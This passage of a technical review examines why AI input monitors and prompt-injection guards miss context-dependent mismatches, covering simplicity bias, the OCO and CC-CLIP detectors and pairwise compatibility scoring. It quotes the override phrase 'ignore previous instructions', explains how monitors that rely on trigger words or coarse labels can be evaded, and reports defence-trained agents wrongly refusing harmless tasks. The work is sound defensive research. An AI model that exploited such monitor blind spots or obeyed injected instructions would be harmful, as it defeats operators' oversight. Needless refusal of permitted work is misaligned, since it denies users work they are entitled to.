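| Mahalanobis, after fine-tuning | 0.723 | 0.885 |

The trade-off between confidence and perplexity held up, and distances outperformed both if the operator chose the right model for the shift. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), which uses the same two categories, calls pre-trained models near perfect at detecting text from another domain. Some of this success comes from easy clues. In one of the background benchmarks, the two kinds of film review average 19 and 230 tokens, so length alone would nearly separate them.

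Chen, Yang and colleagues also investigated why fine-tuning hurts detection of background shift. As they trained a model to classify film reviews, its representations gradually lost information about sentence length and about whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and detection got worse at the same time. A model fine-tuned to label requests as billing or maintenance could lose information about the session in the same way, because assigning the label doesn't require it.

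Averaging the distances from before and after fine-tuning, once they were on the same scale, gave more even results across the two kinds of shift. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary texts, the combined score accepted 37% of OOD texts under background shift and 36% under semantic shift. It still combines two scores that are each computed on the whole text, and the researchers didn't test it on challenge data.

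Confidence can also fail more badly than these averages show. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023), some detectors did worse than guessing when the ordinary data were short film reviews and the OOD data were Yelp reviews. This is probably because the Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues to the verdict, which makes the classifier more confident.

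The strongest counterevidence comes from Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021), in *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*. They trained small models to translate commands into sequences of actions. In one test, the training data contained "jump" by itself and commands such as "run twice", but never "jump twice". The average entropy of a single transformer's output separated new combinations with "jump" from ordinary commands with an AUROC of 0.995. On the other splits of that dataset, the AUROC was between 0.798 and 0.881, and on a second dataset of questions and database queries it was 0.929. Averaging the predictions of five transformers raised all these figures.

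So uncertainty can reveal familiar parts in a new combination, at least when the task forces the model to combine them. However, these models were trained only on the task, and they failed on most of the new combinations. The transformer translated only 0.4% of the new "jump" commands correctly, so high uncertainty was warranted. A large language model can carry out a deletion in a billing session as well as in any other session, and its output may be just as confident there.

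## Simplicity bias as a cause of detector overconfidence

A monitor that reads the whole conversation may still ignore most of it. Suppose the hospital retrains its request classifier on complete sessions. In the training data, the wording of the request nearly always predicts the label, and so does the rest of the conversation. The wording is easier to use because a few words, such as "invoice" and "records", are enough. Once the classifier predicts the label correctly from those words, learning what a billing conversation looks like does little to reduce the training loss. The classifier may then be as confident about the deletion request in a billing session as it was when it read the request alone.

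Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones. It could explain overconfidence, where a model has high confidence on an input without good grounds. The evidence that this can happen is strong, but most of it comes from images and synthetic data.

### Networks that ignore half of an image

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran the clearest experiment, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. A network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right.

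Four standard image networks, each trained on 50,000 of these joined images, classified the test images perfectly. To find out which half they used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with a random one, so that it no longer had anything to do with the label. With random digits, the networks' AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, which is close to guessing. With random photographs, it stayed at 1.00. (AUC here is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is also 0.5 for guessing when the classes are the same size.)

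When Shah and colleagues paired the digits with photographs at random, about half of the zeros appeared above a truck and about half of the ones above a car. These combinations never occur in training, so the images are context-dependent mismatches. The distribution of the logits hardly changed, so a detector that relies on a logit score would have almost no signal to use. The study did not test an OOD detector, but it draws the same conclusion about methods based on logits or softmax probabilities.

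"Simple" must be defined independently of which features the networks end up using. In the paper's synthetic data, a feature's complexity is the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary can have while classifying as well as possible with that feature alone. The easy feature needs one piece, while a harder feature, in which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four. Given one easy feature and 49 hard ones, each a perfect predictor, networks of three types used only the easy one. They did the same with 249 hard features. When the researchers removed the easy feature, the networks learned the hard ones and again reached 100% accuracy, so they already had the capacity to learn them.

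The networks relied on the easy feature even when this lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the easy feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while the hard features always did. The networks' accuracy was about 95%, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. In related tests, changing the optimiser or activation function, or adding dropout, did not help. Starting from a network that already relied on hard features weakened the bias, but the network also began to use the easy feature once it was available.

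These datasets are designed to exaggerate the problem. The cues in the joined images agree in every training example, whereas real conversations contain exceptions that provide some training signal for learning both cues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers used semi-synthetic data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. A monitor fine-tuned from a language model also starts with many complex features, so its simplicity bias is probably less extreme than that of these networks, which started from random weights.

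### From a neglected cue to high confidence

A small example shows how the bias affects confidence. Let $e$ be $+1$ if the wording of a request is typical of maintenance and $-1$ if it is typical of billing, and let $c$ be the same for the rest of the conversation. Suppose the classifier has learned the logit gap

$$z_{\text{maintenance}} - z_{\text{billing}} = 6e + 0.5c$$

For the deletion request in a maintenance session, the gap is 6.5 and the confidence is 0.9985. In a billing session, the contextual cue reverses, but the gap only falls to 5.5 and the confidence to 0.9959. A classifier that gave both cues a weight of 3.25 would have the same confidence in the maintenance session, but its confidence in the billing session would be 0.5.

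The contextual cue still has some effect, since a threshold of 0.997 would separate 0.9985 from 0.9959. But the easy cue also varies, because some maintenance requests are worded more typically than others. If $e$ varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap varies with a standard deviation of 1.2, while reversing the context moves it by only 1. Assuming a normal distribution, the AUROC is 0.72, and a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary requests catches about 7% of the mismatches. Entropy and LogitGap would do no better, because with two classes they depend on the same gap, and changing the temperature wouldn't help either.

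Lopsided weights are sometimes correct. If the two cues are independent given the label and the classes are equally common, a cue that is right with probability $p$ should have a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The weights 6 and 0.5 are therefore correct for cues that are right 99.75% and 62% of the time. In that case, 0.9959 is an accurate estimate of the probability that the label is right, and the classifier isn't overconfident. Simplicity bias can cause overconfidence here only if the classifier gives the contextual cue less weight than its reliability justifies.

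### The dog and the shark

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, give the example of a picture of a dog and a shark together in the sea. A standard model focuses on the dog and has a confidence of 52.9%, compared with 20.8% for a model that divides the image into parts and adds up a prediction from each. They attribute the higher confidence to simplicity bias, arguing that the standard model focuses on easy local cues and neglects the unusual scene.

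One picture can show that a model sometimes attends to a familiar object in an incongruous scene, and that another design can be less confident about the same input, but not how often this happens or whether a detector would miss it. A confidence of 52.9% may be low for this model. If 95% of ordinary images score above 60%, a monitor that flags scores below 60% would still catch the picture. The part-based model's 20.8% may be normal for any picture with several objects. Useful controls would be the same dog in the sea without the shark, and the same dog next to something that belongs in the sea, such as a boat.

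Dai and colleagues treat the shark in the picture as OOD, but in their main experiments they train on ImageNet, whose thousand classes include the great white shark, the tiger shark and the hammerhead. If the model used for the picture was trained on those classes, both animals were familiar and only their combination was unusual. The picture would then be a better example of a context-dependent mismatch, but some of the uncertainty could come from the picture having two correct labels.

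Dai and colleagues don't isolate simplicity bias as the cause. The two models differ in architecture and in how they produce their logits, as well as in where they attend. Dai and colleagues never measure the bias or vary it while holding the rest fixed, and in their ablation they only switch a reconstruction loss and the detection score on and off. Good benchmark results for the full method could therefore have several explanations.

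### What transformers learn first

The closest counterpart for text concerns the order in which a model learns. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interactions between words. In a two-word interaction, one word makes another more likely, as "New" does with "York". Higher-order interactions are effects of three or more words together that smaller groups of those words don't account for.

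The researchers made altered copies of TinyStories in which interactions involved at most 3, 9 or 33 words. They made the copies by rewriting real stories one word at a time with restricted transformers, in which $n$ layers can represent interactions among at most $2^{n-1}+1$ words. In the simplest copies, phrases sound right but sentences make no sense. The researchers then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories, and tested it on the copies during training.

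The model's loss barely changed after 10,000 steps on the three-word copy and levelled off after about 30,000 on the nine-word copy. On the 33-word copy, it was still falling at 100,000 steps. A two-layer model trained to predict the next word also learned the low-order interactions first, within about 500 steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also describes models learning token frequencies and short sequences before more complex structure.

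Rende and colleagues found that transformers learn higher-order interactions later, which is a weaker result than Shah and colleagues' finding that their networks never learned the harder feature. Large language models also train for far longer than the small transformers Rende and colleagues studied. Their result may matter more for a monitor that an operator fine-tunes briefly on a few thousand labelled requests, because training could stop once the easy cues have made the loss low.

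The number of interacting words is also an imperfect measure of how hard a mismatch is to learn. "Delete" in the last turn and "invoice" in the first are only two interacting words, but they are far apart. Rende and colleagues cite work by Cagnetta and colleagues in which transformers trained on artificial grammars needed more data to learn correlations over longer distances. When a request clashes with a long conversation, distance might be a bigger obstacle than the number of interacting words.

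### Guard models and trigger words

Guard models offer more direct evidence that text classifiers rely on easy cues. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) studied guards against prompt injection, which is text meant to override an operator's instructions, often with a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless text to find 113 trigger words, then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 human-checked sentences. The table gives the share of harmless inputs that each guard let through and the share of attacks it caught.

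| Guard | NotInject | Other harmless inputs | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The first three results look the most dramatic, but these guards also flagged about two thirds or more of the other harmless inputs, so trigger words explain only part of their failure. ProtectAI v2 shows the effect of trigger words more clearly, since it let through 86% of other harmless inputs but only 57% of those with trigger words. Li and Liu call 57% close to random guessing, which is a little misleading because every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a guard that never flagged anything would score 100%.

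Their retraining experiment is better evidence about the cause. They ran their own guard on each token in its vocabulary separately and recorded which ones it classified as attacks. A single token can't be an attack, so these were all false positives triggered by the token alone. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the guard from scratch. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76% to 77%. Weakening the link between certain words and the attack label therefore reduced the guard's errors on NotInject, as we would expect if it had been relying on easy cues.

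The improvement may not be as large on real traffic, because the same language model wrote both the extra training sentences and the test in much the same way. Training the existing guard further on the new sentences, instead of starting again, raised its accuracy only to 68%. Removing a shortcut that a model has already learned may be harder than preventing it.

Trigger words such as "ignore" or "override" make a guard classify harmless requests as attacks too readily. NotInject tests for this mistake, which is the opposite of the one in the hospital example. A guard that relies on trigger words might also classify the deletion request as safe too readily, since it contains none, but NotInject can't test for this because all its sentences are harmless.

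Newer guards make fewer of these mistakes. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested several general safety guards on NotInject. The worst, Granite, flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word, 6 of those with two and 12 of those with three. Its average confidence in these false alarms rose from 61% to 71%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged at most four sentences in any group. The trend fits reliance on trigger words, but most of the counts are too small to be strong evidence. A low count can also mean that a guard doesn't check for prompt injection, as with Llama Guard 3 in the table.

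XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.8% for its guard on these prompts, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate. Guards can evidently learn not to flag a prompt because of a single word.

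Lek and colleagues attribute shortcuts and overconfidence to the way guards train, which is to predict a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". When they revealed XSTest prompts from left to right, many guards jumped from low to near-certain suspicion as soon as an alarming fragment appeared. Their own model instead compares how well each verdict explains the whole text:

$$s(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

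Across seven test sets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.088 for the researchers' model, 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.095 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 predicts a verdict in the usual way, so that kind of training doesn't always produce much worse overconfidence. When the researchers used their own model's weights to predict a verdict directly, it classified less accurately on all five test sets they compared. That comparison favours their method, because they had trained the weights for it.

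Another of their tests shows that context does affect guards' judgments. They attached the same safe reply to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, and had each guard classify the reply. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard labeled the reply unsafe 42 percentage points more often, and WildGuard 31 points more often. Here the easy cue was in the context, and the guards relied on it even though the reply was safe.

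Training a model itself to resist attacks can have similar side effects. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested agents on 61 harmless technical passages containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". Llama-3-8B refused none of them before defence training. Afterwards, it refused 70% or 25%, depending on the training method. Li and Zhao attribute these refusals to trigger words. However, the version that refused 25% of the passages also refused 47% of harmless tasks at the first step, before reading any outside text, so the training had probably made it more likely to refuse in general.

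### Rival and overlapping explanations

The dog and the shark also fit an explanation that doesn't involve a preference for simple features. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that logit-based detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than to the presence of new ones. An image that contains both a familiar object and a novel one still has plenty of familiar features, so it gets an ordinary score. In the hospital's case, every word of the request and the session is familiar, and no familiar features are missing.

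The two explanations overlap, because simplicity bias affects which features a network learns and therefore which ones can be familiar. Replacing the conversation with unfamiliar text should distinguish them. If the classifier has learned to ignore the conversation, the score should not change, but if the score measures familiarity, it should become more anomalous.

Networks can also be overconfident simply because an input is far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved this for networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero. Such a network consists of many linear pieces. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays within one piece, where the gap between two logits is

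$$z_1(\alpha x) - z_2(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)^\top x + (b_1 - b_2)$$

with $v_1$, $v_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ fixed. The gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so confidence approaches 1 unless the top logits grow at exactly the same rate. This can happen even to the balanced classifier above. If its cues are 1.1 and −1, the gap is 0.325 and the confidence is 58%. Multiplying both cues by 20 raises the confidence to 99.85%, although they disagree as much as before in relative terms.

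The theorem is probably a poor explanation for the missed deletion request. A sentence can't be multiplied by 20 as a numeric input can, most language models rescale their internal activations at every layer, and the request and the session both fall well within the ordinary data. The theorem is more relevant to a monitor that feeds embeddings of varying magnitude to a small ReLU classifier.

Another possible cause of overconfidence is underspecification, which means that many different solutions fit the training objective about equally well, so chance decides which one a network ends up with. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted an image classifier to blurred photographs by training it to lower the entropy of its own predictions. Five runs with different random seeds ended up about equally confident, with entropy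 between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

Simplicity bias should make different networks' mistakes more similar. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one easy but unreliable feature, the networks all made the same errors, and combining up to ten of them left accuracy at 75%. When all the features were equally simple, different networks relied on different features, and combining ten improved accuracy by about 20%. Combining several guard models, as Feng and colleagues do, should therefore help less if the models all rely on the same easy cue.

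### When a stronger bias helps

Reducing simplicity bias as far as possible would not be a safe general rule. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied the bias in CLIP image models by making the activation functions smoother or rescaling the normalisation layers. They measured the bias as the ratio of the logits' response to coarse patterns in an image to their response to fine detail. In one model, smoothing the activation functions raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42.

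The best setting depended on the task. Models with a stronger simplicity bias were better at classifying images from a shifted distribution and at withstanding attacks designed for another model, while more complex models were better at withstanding attacks designed for them. The first result doesn't necessarily contradict Shah and colleagues, because coarse patterns can be more reliable than fine detail in natural images, and Chang and colleagues define simplicity differently. Classifying shifted images correctly is also a different task from detecting them, so the study by Chang and colleagues doesn't show which setting would be best for an input monitor.

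### An experiment to separate the causes

The hospital could adapt Shah and colleagues' randomisation test to text. It would train request classifiers on conversations in which the wording and the session each indicate the right label 99% of the time, with independent errors and equally common labels. When the two disagree on a request, they are equally strong evidence for opposite labels, so the correct confidence is 50% and anything well above that is overconfidence. The hospital would also train a classifier on the sessions alone, to confirm that it can learn the contextual cue.

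The researchers could then change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | Make the session easier to identify, but no more reliable, by adding a tag such as "Department: billing" | Confidence on mismatches falls towards 50% |
| Familiarity | Replace the clashing conversation with one in an unfamiliar language | The clashing conversation gets an ordinary score and the unfamiliar one doesn't |
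| Distance from the data | Rescale the representations of mismatches to an ordinary length | Confidence falls |
| Underspecification | Retrain with other random seeds | Some classifiers are confident on mismatches and others are not |

More than one of these could be true. The tag is the most informative change for testing simplicity bias because it changes how easy the cue is without changing how reliable it is. Varying the same settings as Chang and colleagues would provide a second check, since this changes the bias but not the data. It can also make all the logits larger or smaller, so the comparison should use recall at a fixed false positive rate instead of raw confidence.

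If the tag made the classifier detect the mismatches, the hospital could also use it as a fix. Its software already records which department opened a session and could add the tag to every request before the monitor checks it.

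## Monitors that split an input into parts and check the combination

A department tag would give the hospital's monitor one reliable fact about the session, but a classifier could still underweight it. A monitor could instead describe each part of an input separately and then check whether the parts belong together. Two recent systems do this for images, so most of the evidence below comes from photographs, and applying it to text involves some guesswork.

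### How object co-occurrence detection works

Dai and colleagues designed object co-occurrence detection (OCO) to counter simplicity bias. It divides an image into parts using slot attention, which learns to find objects without labels showing where they are.

A network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Slot attention then draws a few vectors, called "slots", at random from a learned distribution and compares each slot with every position in the grid. The slots compete for each position through a softmax. If a position matches one slot with a strength of 3 and five others with a strength of 1, the first slot gets 60% of it. Each slot is then updated using an average of the feature vectors, weighted by its share of each position. After a few rounds, the slots usually represent different regions of the image.

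OCO applies the same classifier to each of its six slots and adds up the logits to get a prediction for the whole image. One training loss penalizes wrong predictions. A second, the reconstruction loss, trains the slots to reproduce the original features, so that they continue to represent the image's contents.

Each slot also votes for the class with its highest logit, which gives each image a set of votes such as "dog 4, cat 2". OCO stores every set from the training images that has at least two classes. For each new image, it looks for a stored set that matches exactly, including the number of votes for each class.

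Six votes among 200 classes can produce about 96 billion different sets, far more than any training collection could cover. Yet in a 200-class experiment, 54.9% of ordinary test images had a multi-class set that OCO had already stored, so the votes must fall into a fairly small number of patterns.

These patterns don't always describe what is in the picture. In one photograph of a kelpie, a breed of dog, the slots that covered the background voted for "slug" and "stick insect". The classifier must assign every region to one of its known classes, so a stored set partly records its usual mistakes. Dai and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.43) between how often two classes receive votes together and how similar they are in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They present this as evidence that OCO learns semantic relations. It could also mean that the slots confuse similar classes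 rather than learn which objects share a scene.

### Three cases and three scores

OCO uses the votes to choose a score. A high score means the image looks ordinary. Let $P$ be the confidence of the whole-image prediction, $p_{\max}$ the highest confidence of any slot, and $p_c$ the highest confidence of any slot in class $c$.

| Votes | Score |
|---|---|
| All for one class | $P \times p_{\max}$ |
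| A known combination of classes | Average of $1-(1-p_{c'})(1-p_c)$ over the other classes $c$, where $c'$ is the leading class |
| An unknown combination | $p_{\max}$ |

An unknown combination does not trigger a flag by itself. It only determines which formula OCO uses, and that formula ignores the combination.

The formula for known combinations looks complicated because Dai and colleagues derive it from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence. With two classes, it simplifies to

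$$p_{c'} + (1-p_{c'})\,p_c$$

which is the confidence in one class plus a bonus. If the two confidences are 0.7 and 0.4, a known combination scores 0.82 and an unknown one scores 0.7. OCO therefore gives credit for familiar combinations instead of penalising unfamiliar ones.

The bonus for a known combination almost disappears when one part is very familiar. If the highest confidence is 0.99, an unknown combination scores 0.99 and a known one scores between 0.99 and 1. A text version with the same formulas would have this problem with the hospital's deletion request. The request would clearly be maintenance and the session clearly billing, so the score would be close to 1 even if the two had never occurred together.

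A monitor could instead flag every unknown combination. This would catch 67.9% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs used as an easy OOD test. But up to 45% of ordinary images also lack a known combination. Although some of these would pass because they have votes for only one class, the false positive rate could still be far too high.

### What OCO adds to detection

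Dai and colleagues trained OCO on ImageNet's thousand classes and tested it on five OOD collections, using two networks to produce the features. With ViT, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, OCO had an average AUROC of 0.860. FDBD, the best of nine earlier methods, had 0.839, and OODD almost matched it. With DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, OCO had 0.878 and OODD, the best earlier method, had 0.870.

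At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, OCO still accepted 47% of OOD images with ViT and 39% with DINOv2. The best earlier method accepted 49% and 41%.

OCO was supposed to help most with OOD images that resemble ordinary ones. On SSB-hard, the harder of two such collections, its AUROC with DINOv2 was 0.721, well below OODD's 0.762. With ViT, OCO beat OODD by 0.732 to 0.721. The paper calls OCO's performance on SSB-hard exceptional, but the DINOv2 result doesn't support that.

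The ablation, which used 200 classes, suggests that checking combinations accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. The last column gives the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images.

| Reconstruction loss | Co-occurrence scores | AUROC | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.908 | 36% |
| No | Yes | 0.894 | 42% |
| Yes | No | 0.928 | 31% |
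| Yes | Yes | 0.937 | 28% |

The reconstruction loss alone added 2.0 percentage points of AUROC, and the co-occurrence scores added another 0.9. Without the reconstruction loss, the co-occurrence scores made detection worse, because the slots no longer picked out objects. Performance peaked at six slots and fell sharply with more, apparently because the extra slots split single objects.

A more informative control would keep the same three formulas but assign images to the second and third at random, in the same proportions. This would show whether the lookup itself helps.

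The tests also don't match the problem OCO is meant to solve. The OOD images mostly contain unfamiliar objects or textures, which the classifier has to assign to known classes. The strange sets of votes that result indicate unfamiliar parts. None of the five collections tests familiar objects in an unfamiliar combination, so the results provide little evidence about whether OCO can detect context-dependent mismatches.

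### CC-CLIP and separate branches for subject and context

Mishra and colleagues test that problem directly. They prove that a detector must fail if it represents a matching and a mismatched input in the same way, and they base their system, CC-CLIP, on this result. CC-CLIP passes each image through three branches of the image-text model CLIP, which are meant to represent the subject, the context and the whole scene. CLIP's own weights stay fixed, and each branch has small trainable modules in the first six layers.

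Two losses shape the branches. An alignment loss pulls each one towards its own text description, such as a photo of a sofa for the subject branch and a scene with sofa surroundings for the context branch. A decorrelation loss pushes their representations $z_i$ apart by penalising

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)^2$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

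CC-CLIP also learns two text representations for each subject. One, $t_0$, comes from phrases such as "a sofa in a typical environment", and the other, $t_1$, from phrases such as "a sofa in an unusual place". It combines the three branches into a weighted average $z$, with weights that depend on how well each branch matches $t_1$, and computes the compatibility score

$$s(x) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{sim}(z, t_1) - \mathrm{sim}(z, t_0)\big)$$

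where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A high score means that the subject doesn't fit its context. Someone has to supply the name of the subject, since both text representations depend on it.

If the weights were fixed, the difference inside the brackets would be a sum of one term per branch, apart from a rescaling. A monitor that simply adds separate scores for a request and its session can't detect mismatches, so the variable weights might be essential. The ablation fits this idea, because averaging, fixed weights and the other simple ways of combining the branches had AUROCs of at most 0.722, compared with 0.802 for the full system. But these simpler methods still did much better than chance. Every branch sees the whole image, so even the "subject" branch can learn something about the context.

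Removing the decorrelation loss reduced AUROC to 0.728. Mishra and colleagues report that the branches then became nearly identical, yet this version still beat the best single branch, which had an AUROC of 0.632. Keeping the branches distinct evidently helps, but it can't be the only reason for using three.

### Results on the CAAD images

Mishra and colleagues judged two older image collections of out-of-context objects unsuitable for training such a system. One has only 42 images, all for testing. The other has about 30,000 training images, but its anomalies are physically implausible scenes rather than ordinary subjects in unsuitable settings. The researchers therefore built a new collection, CAAD. Its training set has about 23,000 synthetic images of 15 subjects, such as sofas, boats and people running, in normal and abnormal settings. People checked every image and discarded about a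 fifth of those generated. The test set has 1,026 real photographs of the same subjects, 479 of them abnormal.

| Method | AUROC on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 0.412 |
| InternVL, 1 billion parameters | 0.445 |
| AA-CLIP, the best earlier CLIP-based detector | 0.615 |
| CC-CLIP, trained on normal images only | 0.704 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 0.731 |
| CC-CLIP, four normal and four abnormal images per subject | 0.742 |
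| CC-CLIP, all training images | 0.802 |

InternVL and Qwen2-VL are general vision-language models that were not trained on CAAD. They rated how normal each scene was from 0 to 10. With a differently worded prompt, Qwen2-VL's AUROC fell to 0.695. Both models are small and old by current standards, so a current model might well beat CC-CLIP.

CC-CLIP needs labelled examples of the mismatches it must catch to reach its best result. Without them, its score drops by about ten percentage points, to below Qwen2-VL's. It was also trained and tested on the same 15 subjects. It correctly classified 95% and 97% of the cases in the two older collections, better than earlier methods, but Mishra and colleagues themselves say that simple visual cues often reveal the anomalies in those collections.

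Results ranged from 0.962 for shopping carts to 0.705 for people running. The method did worst on the subject that motivates it, since the paper's main example of a contextual anomaly is a runner on a highway.

An overall AUROC of 0.802 is also too low for many monitors. If both sets of scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of normal scenes would catch about 13% of the abnormal ones.

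### What counts as a part of a text

A conversation is in one respect easier to divide into parts than a photograph, because the software that calls a language model usually already labels the system prompt, the user's messages, retrieved documents and tool results. A monitor could use these labels and treat the assigned task as another part, without needing slot attention.

Researchers have applied slot attention to text, but mostly to find units much smaller than a task or a request. Behjati and Henderson (2021), in *Inducing Meaningful Units from Character Sequences with Slot Attention*, trained a model to reconstruct sentences from slots. They wanted it to divide "she played basketball" into units such as "play", "-ed" and "basket", and the slots learned similar units. The usual random starting points worked poorly, which they attribute to the huge number of different units in a language.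 They had to give each slot its own learned starting point and add a way to remove surplus slots. *PLOT* (2024) uses slot attention to match parts of a person in a photograph with parts of a written description. Neither system separates a task from a request.

The software's labels can also be too coarse. A stranger's instruction hidden in an uploaded invoice is part of the document, so a monitor that describes each document as a whole may record only "invoice". It would need to look for instructions inside documents and treat each one as a separate part. A similar problem arises when a long conversation moves from one task to another.

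Each part then needs a type, such as "billing enquiry" or "deletion". Almost every combination will be new if the types are very specific, but if they are very broad, the monitor can't tell deleting an expired card from deleting a patient's records.

### Counting combinations when most are new

Suppose the hospital splits each input into four parts (department, task, document and request), with 20 types of each. There are 160,000 possible combinations of all four, but only 2,400 pairs of types from different parts. Matching whole sets, as OCO does, would need far more data than counting pairs, but counting pairs will miss a case where three parts are unusual together although no two of them are.

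Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes (2015), in *Beauty and Brains*, score database records by their most unexpected pair of patterns:

$$\max_{X,Y}\; \log_2 \frac{P(X)\,P(Y)}{P(X,Y)}$$

This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair with its sign reversed, in bits. In their example, about half of all people drink Coke and half drink Pepsi, but hardly anyone drinks both. If 1% do, against 25% expected by chance, the pair scores 4.6 bits. The deletion request in a billing session scores about 9 bits. The method also identifies the pair that raised the alarm, which would help whoever reviews it.

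Bertens and colleagues score records that are already in their data, so every pair they score has occurred at least once. An input monitor will often have to score pairs that are absent from its data, and the formula gives those pairs an infinite score. *Entity Embedding-based Anomaly Detection for Heterogeneous Categorical Events* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2016) studied two kinds of computer activity in a company over two weeks. In the second week, 50% of the events of one kind and 37% of the other were combinations absent from the first week.

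Their solution is to learn compatibility instead of looking it up. Each user, program, folder and hour gets a vector of ten numbers, and the score of an event is a weighted sum over its pairs:

$$S(e) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The model can then give a new pair a sensible score if similar pairs have occurred before. It learns the vectors by distinguishing real events from copies with one part randomly swapped, so it needs no labelled anomalies.

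In the tests, the ordinary events were all new combinations from the second week, and the anomalies were copies of them with one part swapped. AUROC was 0.90 and 0.93 for the two kinds of activity, compared with 0.63 and 0.77 for a method based on conditional counts. Real attacks could be harder to detect, because the test anomalies were made in much the same way as the training examples.

The hospital could do the same by moving requests between sessions at random. If the classifier sees equal numbers of real and swapped pairs, the correct probability that a pair of request $r$ and session $c$ is real is

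$$\frac{p(r,c)}{p(r,c)+p(r)\,p(c)}$$

The log-odds of this probability equal the PMI. With the frequencies used earlier, the probability is 67% for the deletion request in a maintenance session and 0.2% in a billing session. Some swapped pairs will be normal by chance, but this doesn't bias the result because the formula already accounts for them.

A request moved from another conversation may mention the wrong patient or invoice number. Because of simplicity bias, the classifier could then learn to check whether names and numbers match instead of whether purposes do, and it would miss a deletion request that used the right name. The hospital could reduce this risk by replacing names and numbers with placeholders before training.

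### Sparing rare but legitimate combinations

CC-CLIP can wrongly flag a combination that is merely rare. It flagged a photograph of a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle, which is an ordinary way to camp. Mishra and colleagues attribute the mistake to gaps in the training data.

One precaution is to estimate how often a combination would have appeared by chance. Suppose the hospital has 25,000 billing requests on record. If deletions make up 1% of all its requests, about 250 of the billing requests would be deletions if requests and sessions were unrelated. Finding none is strong evidence that deletions and billing sessions don't go together. If questions about an obscure tax form make up 0.001% of all requests, the expected number is only 0.25, and there would be a 78% chance of finding none. The monitor should therefore flag the unseen combination for deletions but not for the tax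 questions. An attacker could exploit this rule by making a very rare type of request, so the hospital would also need a monitor for requests that are unusual in any session.

Information about the people involved can also help. Sanna Passino, Turcotte and Heard (2020), in *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation*, studied which computers users log in from and connect to at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the test period, 24% of the links between users and the computers they logged in from were new, as were 15% of the links between users and the computers they connected to. They note that flagging every new link would produce more alerts in a single day than staff could handle.

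Their model gives the probability of a link between user $i$ and computer $j$ as

$$1 - \exp\Big(-\alpha_i \cdot \beta_j - \sum_{k,h} \phi_{kh}\Big)$$

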